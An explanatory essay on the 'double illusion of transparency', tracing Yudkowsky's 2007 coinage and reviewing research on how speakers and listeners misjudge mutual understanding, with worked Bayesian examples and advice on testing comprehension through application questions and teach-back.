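# The double illusion of transparency: how an explanation can fail without either side noticing

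## What the double illusion is and where the idea came from

The double illusion of transparency is a failure of explanation that looks like a success to the person explaining. The explainer assumes that the listener has taken the words as they were meant. When the listener replies, the explainer interprets the reply in that same sense, finds the original idea in it, and concludes that the listener has understood. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, coined the phrase in his blog post *Double Illusion of Transparency* of 24 October 2007.

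The phrase builds on an older one from psychology, the illusion of transparency, which is the habit of overestimating how well other people can tell what one means, thinks or feels. LessWrong's *Illusion of Transparency*, a reference page on the website that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, narrows this to the impression that one's words convey more than they do.

### The conversation of December 2002

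In December 2002, Yudkowsky was preaching on IRC, a system of text chat rooms, that words are a disguised form of Bayesian inference, which means revising how probable one thinks something is as evidence comes in. The idea seemed very simple to him. For example, someone who sees a curved yellow object and calls it a banana is already guessing at things they haven't yet observed, such as its taste.

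One listener did not follow. This worried Yudkowsky because the man had been an enthusiast who told people that Bayes was "the secret of the universe", a phrase Yudkowsky himself was known to use. In a private chat, Yudkowsky tried to explain the sticking point again and failed. He went back to the immediate prerequisites, which he had thought obvious, but the listener did not understand those either. He then went back to Bayes's theorem itself and found that the listener could not work out the probability that a fruit is a banana given that it is yellow. The man kept confusing this with the probability that a banana is yellow.

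The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the theorem as a simple formula for calculating conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of one thing given another. A made-up count of 100 fruits illustrates both the formula and the listener's mistake.

| | Yellow | Not yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other fruit | 12 | 68 | 80 |
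| All fruit | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 20 bananas, 18 are yellow, so p(yellow|banana), read as "the probability of yellow given banana", is 90%. Of the 30 yellow fruits, 18 are bananas, so p(banana|yellow) is 18/30, or 60%. The theorem gets from one number to the other:

p(banana|yellow) = p(yellow|banana) × p(banana) / p(yellow) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.6

Before anyone looks at the colour, the chance that the fruit is a banana is 20%. Seeing yellow raises it to 60%. The same result can be calculated using odds. Yellow turns up in 90% of bananas and 15% of other fruit, so it is six times as probable if the fruit is a banana. Statisticians call that six the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds of 20 to 80 by six gives 120 to 80, which is 60%.

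Someone who confuses the two conditional probabilities will answer 90%. The error is tolerable here, but it grows when the thing in question is rare. *An intuitive explanation of Bayes' theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2003), the essay that resulted from this conversation, gives a problem about breast cancer screening. One percent of the women screened have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has a little under an 8% chance of having cancer. The listener on IRC would have made the same mistake as before and answered 80%.

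### Two errors on the explainer's side

Yudkowsky was shaken more by who had made the mistake than by the mistake itself. According to *Double Illusion of Transparency*, he had a clear picture of successful teaching until then. He would announce that Bayes's theorem was the secret of the universe, someone would answer that yes, it is the secret of the universe, and he would believe he had conveyed the knowledge and verified that it was received. Afterwards he identified two separate errors in that picture.

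In the first illusion, the explainer assumes that the listener hears the intended meaning. In the second, the explainer assumes that the listener's reply means what the explainer would have meant by those words. Yudkowsky had made the second assumption whenever someone repeated his sentences to him in a slightly different word order. He had treated words as if they made meaning clear in both directions, from him to the listener and from the listener to him.

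Yudkowsky attributes the illusion to self-anchoring, which means modelling another mind by starting from one's own and adjusting too little. An example appears in the comments under *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, a post he had published the day before. He had written the Bayes essay for elementary school pupils, and a reader asked whether he really thought they could handle the screening problem. He answered that he would have had no trouble with it at seven. He had known that other children were worse at mathematics, but he had made far too small an allowance for it.

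Self-anchoring of this kind explains why someone would give an explanation that is too advanced for the listener. Yudkowsky's new suggestion was that it also affects how the explainer interprets the listener's reply. This is plausible because a person who knows what a sentence is supposed to mean can hardly hear it as meaningless.

A commenter under the post described a similar surprise after explaining Cantor's diagonal argument, a proof that some infinite sets are larger than others, to a group of gifted 13-year-olds. The commenter thought they were following the whole way through, but at the end they cried out, "But infinity is infinity!"

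### Who is deceived

People commonly read "double" another way, as meaning that each party has an illusion, with both the explainer and the listener wrongly thinking the explanation worked. The Learning Subwiki page *Illusion of transparency* divides listeners who are not following into those who know it and those who believe they understand but are building a different mental model from the one intended. It uses "double illusion" only for the second case. Yudkowsky came close to the common reading himself in April 2009, when he reduced the double illusion and two related ideas, in *Practical Advice Backed by Deep Theories*, to a warning that explainers overestimate how much they explain and listeners overestimate how much they hear. In the summary accompanying LessWrong's 2011 rerun of the 2007 post, which is closer to the original, the explainer reads the intended meaning into a reply that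 merely rephrases the explanation.

The listener's false belief is a separate error, the illusion of understanding. The man on IRC probably had it, since people who announce the secret of the universe tend to think they know it. But Yudkowsky does not report asking him, and it is unclear whether the man knew he was stuck by the time of the private chat. The episode is direct evidence only for the two errors that Yudkowsky could observe in himself.

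Those two errors can occur even when the listener knows they don't understand. Yudkowsky had read Robert Pirsig, who wrote *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, on students who repeat the teacher's sentences in altered form. He had thought of this as a tactic for getting good grades, and he was not grading anyone. A student who does it knowingly has no illusion of understanding, but the teacher can still make both errors. The failure is harder to catch when the listener sincerely believes they understand, because a listener who knows they are lost can ask a question.

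### Why feedback did not settle it

*Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!* had advised explainers to aim several levels lower than feels necessary. The economist Robin Hanson, who ran the blog where both posts appeared, commented that feedback is the best way to correct one's aim. Explainers with access to their intended audience, as teachers often have, can find out in practice what works. Yudkowsky agreed, but in the next post he raised the possibility that an explainer might also overestimate how much understanding the feedback shows.

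This is why the second illusion matters more in practice. An explainer with only the first illusion can ask the listener, learn that the words failed, and try others. Once the second illusion is in place, asking makes things worse, because each reply sounds like confirmation. The explainer becomes more confident and builds the next idea on one the listener never understood. Yudkowsky had been arguing for a thesis about words whose prerequisites depended on Bayes's theorem, and he discovered the gap in understanding of the theorem only after his argument for the thesis had failed.

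The explainer's mistake resembles the one about bananas. A listener who has understood will very probably agree and restate the point, but people who have not understood do this too, so the explainer cannot conclude from it that the listener has very probably understood.

Hanson's advice still holds, but the kind of feedback matters. On IRC, the feedback that exposed the failure was a problem with a right answer. Questions alone don't guarantee that a failure will be noticed. When a commenter on the 2011 rerun proposed that Socratic questioning had solved the problem some 2,500 years ago, another replied that a questioner who already knows the conclusion will overestimate how obvious each step is. Explainers may also have a motive for not checking. Learning Subwiki suggests that they choose methods that are unlikely to expose the illusion, since a lecturer who learns that the class missed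 the first half can no longer move comfortably on to the second.

Yudkowsky had thought that universities were a credentialing racket and that books were all a learner needed. His small discovery led him to conclude that explaining complicated things really does take months or years of textbooks and instructors, and that this was why nobody had taken up his ideas about AI. One commenter objected that there is a big difference between "not worth doing" and "impossible", which seems right, and someone conceded in reply that sufficiently intelligent and diligent people can learn physics over some months.

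### The lineage and the book

Accounts of the illusion of transparency usually credit the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec, who in 1998 studied people's belief that inner states such as disgust show more than they do. Yudkowsky's companion post of 20 October 2007, *Illusion of Transparency*, instead draws on experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues on whether listeners catch a speaker's meaning. The earliest paper it cites, from 1994, already has "The Illusory Transparency of Intention" in its title. The post mentions Gilovich only in a footnote, as an editor of the volume containing a chapter by Keysar and Dale Barr.

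The correction matters beyond giving proper credit, because the double illusion concerns the meaning of words and Keysar's work is the closer precursor. That work provides evidence for the first illusion. For the second, the 2007 post describes one conversation and offers a conjecture about self-anchoring, but cites no experiment.

*Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 book of Yudkowsky's edited posts from 2006 to 2009, leaves out both the double illusion post and *Explainers Shoot High*. It includes the companion post and "Expecting Short Inferential Distances", about the number of reasoning steps between what a listener accepts and the claim being explained. The term "double illusion" appears in *Practical Advice Backed by Deep Theories*, one of the last essays in the book, next to the line about explainers and listeners both overestimating. Readers of the book therefore see the term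 without the IRC episode and with both parties described as deceived, which may have helped the common reading spread. The book also reprints an abridged version of *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, without the post in which Yudkowsky explains why he wrote it.

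## How well speakers and listeners judge whether they understood each other

In 1998 experiments by Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, people who had something to hide overestimated how many observers could tell. Some participants lied to an audience, and others kept a straight face while sipping a foul-tasting drink. Explaining differs because an explainer wants the listener to see what they have in mind and chooses words for that purpose. In the relevant experiments, one person tries to convey a meaning, another tries to understand it, and someone judges whether it worked. Many of these experiments come from Boaz Keysar's group at the University of Chicago.

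### Knowing the meaning in advance

Some of Keysar's early experiments had no live speaker. In one that Yudkowsky recounts in *Illusion of Transparency*, Mark eats at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous". Keysar told some participants that the food and service had been poor, and 59% of them thought the message was sarcastic and that June would notice. Among those told that the dinner was excellent, 3% expected her to hear sarcasm, although the message was the same. Others, told that the dinner was bad but that Mark wanted to conceal it, expected June to take the message as sincere. Participants seem to have assumed that June would take the message however Mark wanted her to.

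Keysar and Bridget Bly found something similar with idioms that had fallen out of use. They taught one group that "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and another that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group expected a listener who had never heard the phrase to give it the meaning that group had learned.

### What a speaker's confidence is worth

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, tested speakers with real listeners. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, described the set-up. Forty pairs, mostly undergraduates, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences. Twelve had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either person might have the gun. The other four contained a word with two senses. The speaker read each sentence aloud, trying to convey an assigned meaning, and the listener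 said which meaning was intended. After each sentence, the speaker turned away so as not to see the listener's face, then judged whether the listener had understood.

Speakers thought they had conveyed their meaning 72% of the time, but listeners chose the right meaning 61% of the time. A listener guessing between two meanings would be right half the time, so 61% is only slightly better than chance. If listeners who got nothing from the speaker's voice guessed at random, the voice made the meaning clear in only about 22% of cases.

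The speakers' errors were lopsided. When the listener had misunderstood, the speaker believed the attempt had worked 46% of the time. When the listener had understood, the speaker doubted it only 12% of the time. For every 100 sentences, that gives roughly these numbers:

| | Listener understood | Listener misunderstood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker confident | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Speaker doubtful | 7 | 21 | 28 |
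| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

Like the table for bananas, this one can be used to calculate how probable it is that the listener understood, given that the speaker feels confident. Speakers were confident after 88% of successes and 46% of failures, so the likelihood ratio is 0.88/0.46, or about 1.9. Confidence therefore raises the chance of success from 61% to only about 75%. Doubt was better evidence, because it was 4.5 times as probable after a failure as after a success. It lowers the chance of success from 61% to about 26%. Speakers in this experiment would have done well to act on every doubt and to give little weight to feeling confident.

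The calculation depends on what the 46% refers to, and accounts of the study disagree. The Chicago Maroon and Schonwald, in the university news office's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both say it is the share of confident judgements that were wrong. Keysar (2008), in *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, puts that share at 50%. Neither figure fits the totals. If 46% of confident judgements were wrong, confident speakers succeeded only 54% of the time, less often than speakers in general, so confidence would be a sign of failure. Yudkowsky's version, used here, reproduces the 72%. Still, the 50% comes from one of the experimenters, so 75% is best treated as the favourable estimate. Keysar also wrote that only about 10% of speakers were well calibrated and that the great majority overestimated themselves.

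In a second experiment, 37 people who knew the intended meanings listened to recordings of the speakers. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. This counts against the idea that knowing a meaning is enough to make it seem obvious, since the overhearers knew it as well as the speakers did. Keysar's explanation was that speaking takes mental effort, and that speakers know which pauses and stresses they have put in. A speaker who stresses "Angela" to show that she has the gun hears that stress as unmistakable. It is less clear why the readers of Mark's message were so sure of what June would hear, since they were not speaking either. But if the result holds for explanations, a colleague who knows the subject and listens to the conversation may judge its success better than the person explaining.

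### What the listener's confidence is worth

Asking listeners whether they understood would not have helped speakers check their own impressions in Keysar and Henly's experiment, because listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau, Geipel and colleagues studied this more closely with 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers.

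The pairs sat back to back, so listeners had to judge the meaning from the speaker's voice alone. Each of the 12 phrases had four possible meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly enquiry, an accusation of infidelity, a suspicion that the other person was planning a surprise, or annoyance at someone arriving half an hour late. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Speakers thought listeners had chosen correctly 70% of the time, and listeners overestimated even more, at 85%.

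The researchers also played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese, giving them English translations of the phrases and the four possible meanings. Intonation evidently conveyed some of the meaning even to these listeners, who were right 35% of the time but believed they were right 65% of the time. The Chinese speakers had expected listeners who knew no Chinese to be right 50% of the time.

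The published percentages also allow the same calculation for the listener's belief and for cases where both parties agreed that the attempt had worked.

| Who believed it had worked | Success rate overall | Success rate given that belief | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, English sentences with two meanings | 61% | 75% | 1.9 |
| Speaker, Mandarin phrases with four meanings | 44% | 50% | 1.3 |
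| Listener, same phrases | 44% | 46% | 1.1 |
| Both, same phrases | 44% | 52% | 1.4 |
| Both, listener knows no Chinese | 35% | 42% | 1.3 |

The Mandarin listeners' belief that they had understood had a likelihood ratio close to 1, which made it almost worthless as evidence that they had. If an explainer hears "yes, I understand" from such a listener and interprets it exactly as the listener meant it, the second illusion is absent. The explainer still learns almost nothing, because the listener's sincere belief has little connection with the truth.

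Agreement between speaker and listener was not a much better sign of success. Among the Mandarin pairs, both believed that the attempt had succeeded on 61% of phrases, and they were wrong in 48% of those cases, or about 29% of all phrases. People commonly take the double illusion to mean this kind of case, in which both parties are deceived.

### Friends, spouses and neighbouring languages

In 2011, Savitsky, Keysar and others tested whether married couples understand each other better than strangers do, using ambiguous phrases of the kind that Lau and colleagues later adapted. Speakers were more confident that a spouse had understood them than that a stranger had, but the spouses did no better, according to UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds*. The team found the same pattern with friends in an experiment on 60 students at Williams College.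 Savitsky's explanation is that closeness leads people to stop considering each other's perspective.

Keysar's 2008 chapter also reports a result from his work with Shali Wu that is closer to what happens in teaching. The more information two people already shared, the more likely one was to confuse the other when talking about something new. Perhaps speakers have only a rough sense of how much knowledge they share with someone, and when they think they share a lot, they take less care over the particular thing the other person doesn't know.

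Listeners also overestimate how well they understand. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), native Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to Northern Jiangsu Chinese. The reverse was true for native Mandarin speakers. The closer language made listeners more confident, and this accounted for the larger overestimate. If technical vocabulary works like a neighbouring language, a listener who half recognises the terms could overestimate their understanding more than a complete beginner would, though nobody in these experiments was learning a concept.

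### From ambiguous sentences to real explanations

An obvious objection is that Keysar and Henly chose deliberately ambiguous sentences and had speakers read them as written. In ordinary conversation, context usually makes clear who has the gun, and a speaker who notices an ambiguity can choose other words. Keysar replied that the experiment probably understates the problem, because his speakers knew both meanings of every sentence, whereas people in conversation seldom think about what else their words might mean.

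The objection and Keysar's reply both seem right. The objection is about how often people misunderstand each other, and it is a good reason not to apply the 39% failure rate to lectures or seminars. But the warning should still have helped speakers notice when they had been misunderstood, which is the subject of Keysar's reply.

Another difference from explanation is that the listeners in these tasks chose from two or four meanings they already understood, one of which was correct. Explanation is harder in this respect, because someone learning Bayes's theorem for the first time doesn't yet have the right meaning to choose and may fit the words to an idea they already hold. But a good explanation includes repetition and examples, so one misunderstood sentence needn't ruin it.

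A more serious limit is that the listener does not reply. Lau and colleagues apply their results directly to one-way communication, such as letters, lectures and webinars, but only tentatively to conversation, where people can ask questions and repair misunderstandings.

### The dispute over shared knowledge

How much conversation helps depends partly on whether people keep track of what the other person knows, which researchers have long disputed. Herbert Clark and his school think they do. In their view, speakers and listeners cooperate, and speakers fit what they say to their addressee. *Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) traces this view back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Keysar thinks people usually anchor on their own perspective, and that correcting for this takes effort and often fails.

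His main evidence comes from a game in which a "director" sits across a table from a participant and tells them which objects to move. The participant can see three trucks but knows that the smallest is hidden from the director. The director then says to move the small truck. Adults glance at the hidden truck just as quickly as young children do, but they correct themselves more often, reaching for it after 21% of such glances, compared with 51% for children. Even so, about 80% of adults make this mistake at least once in a session.

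Critics answered that the hidden truck was the best match for the words "small truck", which biased listeners against using the shared perspective. In 2003 Joy Hanna and colleagues used hidden and visible objects that fitted the description equally well. Listeners favoured the visible one very early on, although the hidden one still distracted them. Keysar responded with an experiment in which the two trucks were the same size. Adults made mistakes just as often, and tended to ask "which truck?" when the director could have meant only one.

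Keysar and Dale Barr found that once people settle on a name for an object with one partner, they expect a new partner to use it too, even though the new partner never agreed to it. Sarah Brown-Schmidt reported in 2009 that listeners do distinguish between partners in live conversation, but not when they listen to recordings of the same descriptions. This is probably the most important finding against Keysar for anyone who explains things face to face, because so many of the experiments on overestimation lacked live conversation.

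There is also good evidence that speakers adjust to their listeners. Galati and Brennan (2009), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, had people tell the same cartoon story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. They shortened it more for someone who had already heard it than for someone new, so they were not just saving themselves effort. Galati and Brennan suggested that speakers can do this by tracking only whether the listener has heard the story before. That is useful for cartoons, but it would mislead a teacher. A student who has heard the definition of conditional probability may not have understood it, but the teacher will still shorten it next time.

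Keysar accepts that people can adjust for another person's perspective. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues found that people relied more on their own perspective under time pressure and less when they had an incentive to be accurate. When Wu and Keysar ran a version of the game at Chicago, the hidden object almost never confused students who were native Mandarin speakers, but it confused most native English speakers at least once. Yet the Mandarin speakers in the study by Lau and colleagues greatly overestimated how well they had conveyed their meaning. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants differ, but it suggests that tracking what someone can see, which can be checked directly, is easier than tracking what they have understood.

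Keysar gives two reasons why conversation seems to go so well. Context often supplies the meaning even when neither person is thinking about the other, and people have no idea how well their conversations really go. For example, if someone praises a film and a friend takes the praise as sarcasm, they may go on to discuss other films without either of them noticing the misunderstanding. The second reason is hard to test from inside a conversation because nothing in the conversation reveals the misunderstandings that matter.

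### Whether people notice that a reply does not fit

In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) created communication failures that an outsider could see. Two pairs of students chatted at the same time by instant message, each pair about its own cartoon of five famous people, and neither pair knew that the other existed. Four times in 15 minutes, the software swapped the partners for 30 seconds, so that messages meant for someone in the other pair arrived under the usual label, "Partner". Afterwards the researchers told the students that half of all participants had received a stranger's messages in this way, and offered them three dollars for guessing correctly whether it had happened to them.

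Each of the two studies had 20 students. In the first, the pairs looked for differences in colour between their copies of the cartoon, and in the second they discussed which of the famous people they would like to spend a day with. Galantucci and Roberts set aside six people whose answers contradicted each other. Thirteen of the other 34 said that nobody had interfered with their chat. The researchers had described such a mix-up to 20 students and professors, all of whom expected people to notice it.

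The true number of students who missed the swap may be higher. Galantucci and Roberts ran another 20 students with no swaps, and six of them wrongly said that they had received a stranger's messages. Of the 40 students whose partners were swapped, including the six who gave inconsistent answers, 26 said the same. If about 30% of people would say this even without a swap, only about half of the 40 noticed it. This correction is rough, and the samples are small. The clues were plain enough that four judges who read the transcripts, knowing what to look for, misclassified only one of the 20 swapped chats from the first study and four of the 20 from the second.

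This is the nearest thing to an experiment on the second illusion. A participant received words that someone else had written about another subject, and took them as a reply to their own messages. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that listeners expect a reply to be relevant and so explain away whatever doesn't fit, much as Yudkowsky supposed he had done. But these students were not explaining anything or checking whether a partner had understood. The researchers also did not ask them what they thought the stray messages meant, so some may have been briefly puzzled and carried on.

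Lau and colleagues give a real-life example of a reply that hid a misunderstanding. A travel agent asked Y. Bassok over the phone for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", and the agent, hearing "why", explained that they needed it for the reservation. He realized what had happened, told her that Y was his initial, and spelled his surname letter by letter. The agent answered "OK", but the ticket she posted was made out to Y. Bass. She had apparently heard the final O and K as the question "OK?" Her answer sounded like confirmation of the spelling, so he had no reason to check again.

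None of these experiments tests the second illusion directly. A direct test would have an explainer judge from a listener's reply whether the listener had understood, and would measure the listener's understanding separately. Keysar and Henly's speakers turned away before they could get a reply, and the speakers in the Mandarin study never heard one. The overhearers' results are, if anything, mild evidence against the illusion, because the overhearers knew the intended meaning, listened to someone else's words, and did not overrate how well those words conveyed it. But they were predicting how a third person would interpret a sentence, whereas an explainer has to work out what the listener meant by a reply, and usually hopes that the explanation has worked.

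## How to choose a starting point and test understanding

In those experiments, the speaker's confidence and the listener's confidence were both weak evidence of understanding. An explainer can get better evidence by deciding beforehand what someone who understood would be able to do, and then asking the listener to do it. Yudkowsky's posts of October 2007 imply a method, though he never set it out. The explainer lists the ideas that the claim depends on, finds the last one the listener can already use, and explains the rest one at a time from there, testing the listener on each before moving on.

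The breast cancer screening problem from his Bayes essay illustrates all of this. In the problem, 1% of women have cancer, and 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it test positive. To work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer, a listener must take percentages of numbers, keep track of which group each percentage refers to, and see that positive results come from both groups. Four questions test these abilities. Of 10,000 women, how many have cancer? How many of those test positive? How many of the women without cancer test positive? What share of all the women who test positive have cancer? The explanation should start at the first question the listener gets wrong.

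With a longer list, starting in the middle is quicker. If there are seven ideas and each depends on the one before, three questions are enough to find how far the listener's knowledge goes, provided the answers are reliable.

### Why explainers start too far along

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (22 October 2007), Yudkowsky argued that people systematically underestimate inferential distance, the number of steps from what a listener accepts to the claim. He offered an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, so everyone had the same background knowledge. Someone who discovered an oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. Anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky suggested that people still expect every explanation to be about one step long.

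This is a conjecture that the post doesn't test. One commenter doubted that knowledge was ever so evenly shared, since shamans in isolated cultures today train for years. When another offered a similar evolutionary explanation for why children are gullible and adults sceptical, someone replied with an equally neat one that predicted the opposite. But the practical advice doesn't depend on the evolutionary argument, because self-anchoring would be enough to make explainers start too far along.

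Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who justifies evolution by saying that it is the simplest explanation. This works on a physicist, who has learned how simple theories triumphed from Newton to Einstein. Someone who hasn't learned that history finds the remark mildly interesting, but doesn't see much use for simplicity in understanding office politics or fixing a car. The biologist comes across as arrogant to this listener and concludes that non-scientists are idiots.

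Explaining what "simplest" means would probably not be enough for the biologist. According to LessWrong's reference page on inferential distance, someone without a science background would first need to know what counts as evidence and why some kinds are worth more than others. Yudkowsky observes that explainers who fail have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more. He also warns them not to show more confidence in an argument than the audience yet has reason to share.

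The listener's objection at least shows the biologist that the explanation failed. A friendlier listener might have agreed that evolution is the simplest explanation without knowing why simplicity matters. A listener can repeat the conclusion of a long argument without having followed any of its steps, which can leave both sides under the illusion that the explanation worked.

Listeners may also fill gaps in an explanation with their own guesses. A commenter described a biochemistry lecture on using similarities between proteins to predict what they do. The general idea seemed logical, so the commenter imagined how it might be done and fitted everything the lecturer said into that scheme. The commenter questioned the specifics only at the end, and then realized that they had understood nothing beyond the words "homology" and "prediction". A few minutes earlier, they could probably have given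 a fluent summary.

### How low to aim

Yudkowsky wrote his Bayes essay for elementary school pupils, but according to *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, the people who thanked him for it were confused undergraduates, journalists and professors from other fields. He later saw that it assumed readers knew what a probability is, gave at most one example of each idea, and included no homework problems. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle had told him that an account of his field written for outside academics or even reporters became one of his most popular papers among specialists. These are only two anecdotes, and fan mail comes from the readers a text has helped, but both writers explained their subjects at a higher level than they intended.

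Starting at a more basic level takes time and bores people who don't need it. Yudkowsky received about as many complaints that the essay was too long as that it was too short. A commenter who lectured admitted to skipping material they had known for a long time, partly to avoid boring the students.

Telling people that the inferential distance is too great can also seem condescending, and LessWrong's page warns that most take offence. One commenter suggested that the speaker admit evolution sounded crazy to them too at first, and offer to explain it to anyone curious enough to spend the time. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* similarly recommends that surgeons introduce a check of the patient's understanding with words such as "I want to make sure", which puts the focus on how well the two are communicating.

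In a one-to-one conversation, starting too low is usually less harmful than starting too high. Listeners who already know something can say so, and the explainer can skip ahead, but listeners who are lost may just nod. No single level suits a whole class. One commenter with teaching experience observed that pupils who have supposedly learned the same things differ hugely, so the teacher has to choose which of them to address.

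### Paraphrase and application questions

A paraphrase restates the explanation in slightly different words. An application question presents a new case that the listener can answer correctly only by using the idea. Invented numbers can illustrate how much the choice between these tests matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a listener understood the explanation. Of the people who understood, 95% can paraphrase it, but so can 70% of those who did not. The application question separates the two groups more clearly, since 85% of those who understood can answer it, compared with 10% of those who did not.

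| | Succeed, of 100 who understood | Succeed, of 100 who did not | Likelihood ratio of success | Chance of understanding after success | Chance of understanding after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 95 | 70 | 1.4 | 58% | 14% |
| Application question | 85 | 10 | 8.5 | 89% | 14% |

A good paraphrase raises the chance that the listener understood from 50% to 95/165, or 58%. A correct answer to the application question raises it to 85/95, or 89%. On these numbers, failing either test is equally strong evidence that the listener didn't understand. But of every 100 listeners who haven't understood, only 30 fail the paraphrase test, while 90 fail the application question. So an explainer who hears a garbled paraphrase should go back over the explanation, but a good paraphrase is little reason to move on.

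The difference grows over a chain of ideas. If a listener has a 90% chance of understanding each of five ideas, independently of the others, the chance of understanding all five is 59%. It rises to 67% if they paraphrase each idea successfully, and to 94% if they correctly answer an application question about each one.

A good question can also show what went wrong. These are some answers a listener might give to the screening problem:

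| Answer | Probable mistake |
|---|---|
| 7.8% | None |
| 80% | Swapping the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test |
| 89% | Weighing 80% against 9.6% while forgetting that cancer is rare |
| 1% | Ignoring the test result |
| 0.8% | Giving the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive |

Someone who answers 80% needs help with conditional probability, while someone who answers 89% needs a reminder of how few women have cancer. Either might say "I don't follow", so that reply doesn't show which help they need. The problem can reveal that a listener has confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test, but only because the right answer is so far from 80%. If the same number of women had cancer as tested positive, the two probabilities would be equal, and a listener who confused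 them would be right by accident. The problem is also well known, so it helps to change the numbers in case the listener remembers the answer.

### What physics teachers found

Physics teachers have good evidence that students can state a law, and even calculate with it, without understanding it. Newton's third law says that two objects always exert equal and opposite forces on each other. In *Peer Instruction*, Mazur (1997) describes teaching introductory physics at Harvard until 1990. His students gave him very positive evaluations and did well on problems he considered difficult. He then read articles by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes about students who had studied physics for a couple of months. All could recite the third law and most could use it in numerical problems, but many firmly believed that when a heavy truck collides with a light car, the truck exerts the larger force.

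Mazur thought his own students would do better, and gave them Halloun and Hestenes's test. One of them asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or "by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on this simple test than on a midterm about much harder material. The student who asked could apparently have given Mazur's answers, so asking for a paraphrase would not have shown that the student thought about the problems differently.

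*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers come from common-sense beliefs about motion, and lists 28 of these misconceptions. Students who say that a truck pushes harder than a car when the two collide, for example, tend to picture a collision as a struggle in which the stronger side exerts more force. Hestenes and his colleagues consider errors more informative than correct answers. They also advise against relying on any single question, because students who don't think in Newton's terms sometimes choose the right answer, and only a consistent pattern of right answers shows that a student does.

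Most physics professors at first thought the questions too trivial to be informative. At Arizona State University, a regular course raised the average score from 52% to 63%. At Harvard, 186 students averaged 77% after their course, which is respectable but low for trivial questions. Better teaching seems to help, since Malcolm Wells, who helped write the test, raised the average in his high-school honours class from 42% to 78%. But his method may be hard to pass on. When other high-school teachers spent six weeks learning it, only a couple got significantly better results the next year.

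Hestenes and colleagues also interviewed 16 graduate students about buoyancy. Only two really understood it. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but didn't know that the upward force comes from a difference in pressure.

Figures that Hestenes gave in 1998 allow a rough check on the invented numbers for paraphrase. He wrote that nearly 80% of students in introductory college physics could state the third law at the start of the course, and that fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. If everyone who understood the law could state it, then in a group of 100 students, about 65 of the 85 who didn't understand it could state it too. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3, close to the 1.4 in the table. The two figures come from opposite ends of the course, but even more students could presumably state the law by the end, which would lower the ratio.

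Students can misjudge how much they have learned, so their impression can't replace a test. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues reported that Harvard physics students who worked on problems in class scored higher on a test than students who listened to polished lectures, but felt they had learned less. An explainer who goes by how satisfied the listener seems could therefore choose the explanation that teaches less.

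Students don't always feel they learn less in active classes. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* does report a similar pattern, with 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity feeling they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more in active sessions, perhaps because advanced students are better at judging their own learning.

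### Teach-back in medicine

Many doctors and nurses check understanding with a method called teach-back. The patient explains the instructions in their own words, and the clinician corrects any mistakes and asks again. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants.

The clearest benefit was in measuring children's medicine. In a trial by Yin and colleagues, 5.4% of carers in the teach-back group got a daily dose wrong by more than 20%, compared with 47.8% of those who received standard advice. However, the teach-back group also received plain-language instructions with pictures, a demonstration and a standard measuring tool, so it is unclear how much teach-back contributed.

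A trial by Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of teach-back. They used pictures to show 85 carers how much toothpaste to put on a child's brush, and about half the carers also did teach-back. Those carers were more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Şenol and colleagues judged none of the results they assessed to be at low risk of bias. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, which found no consistent effect on adult patients' knowledge.

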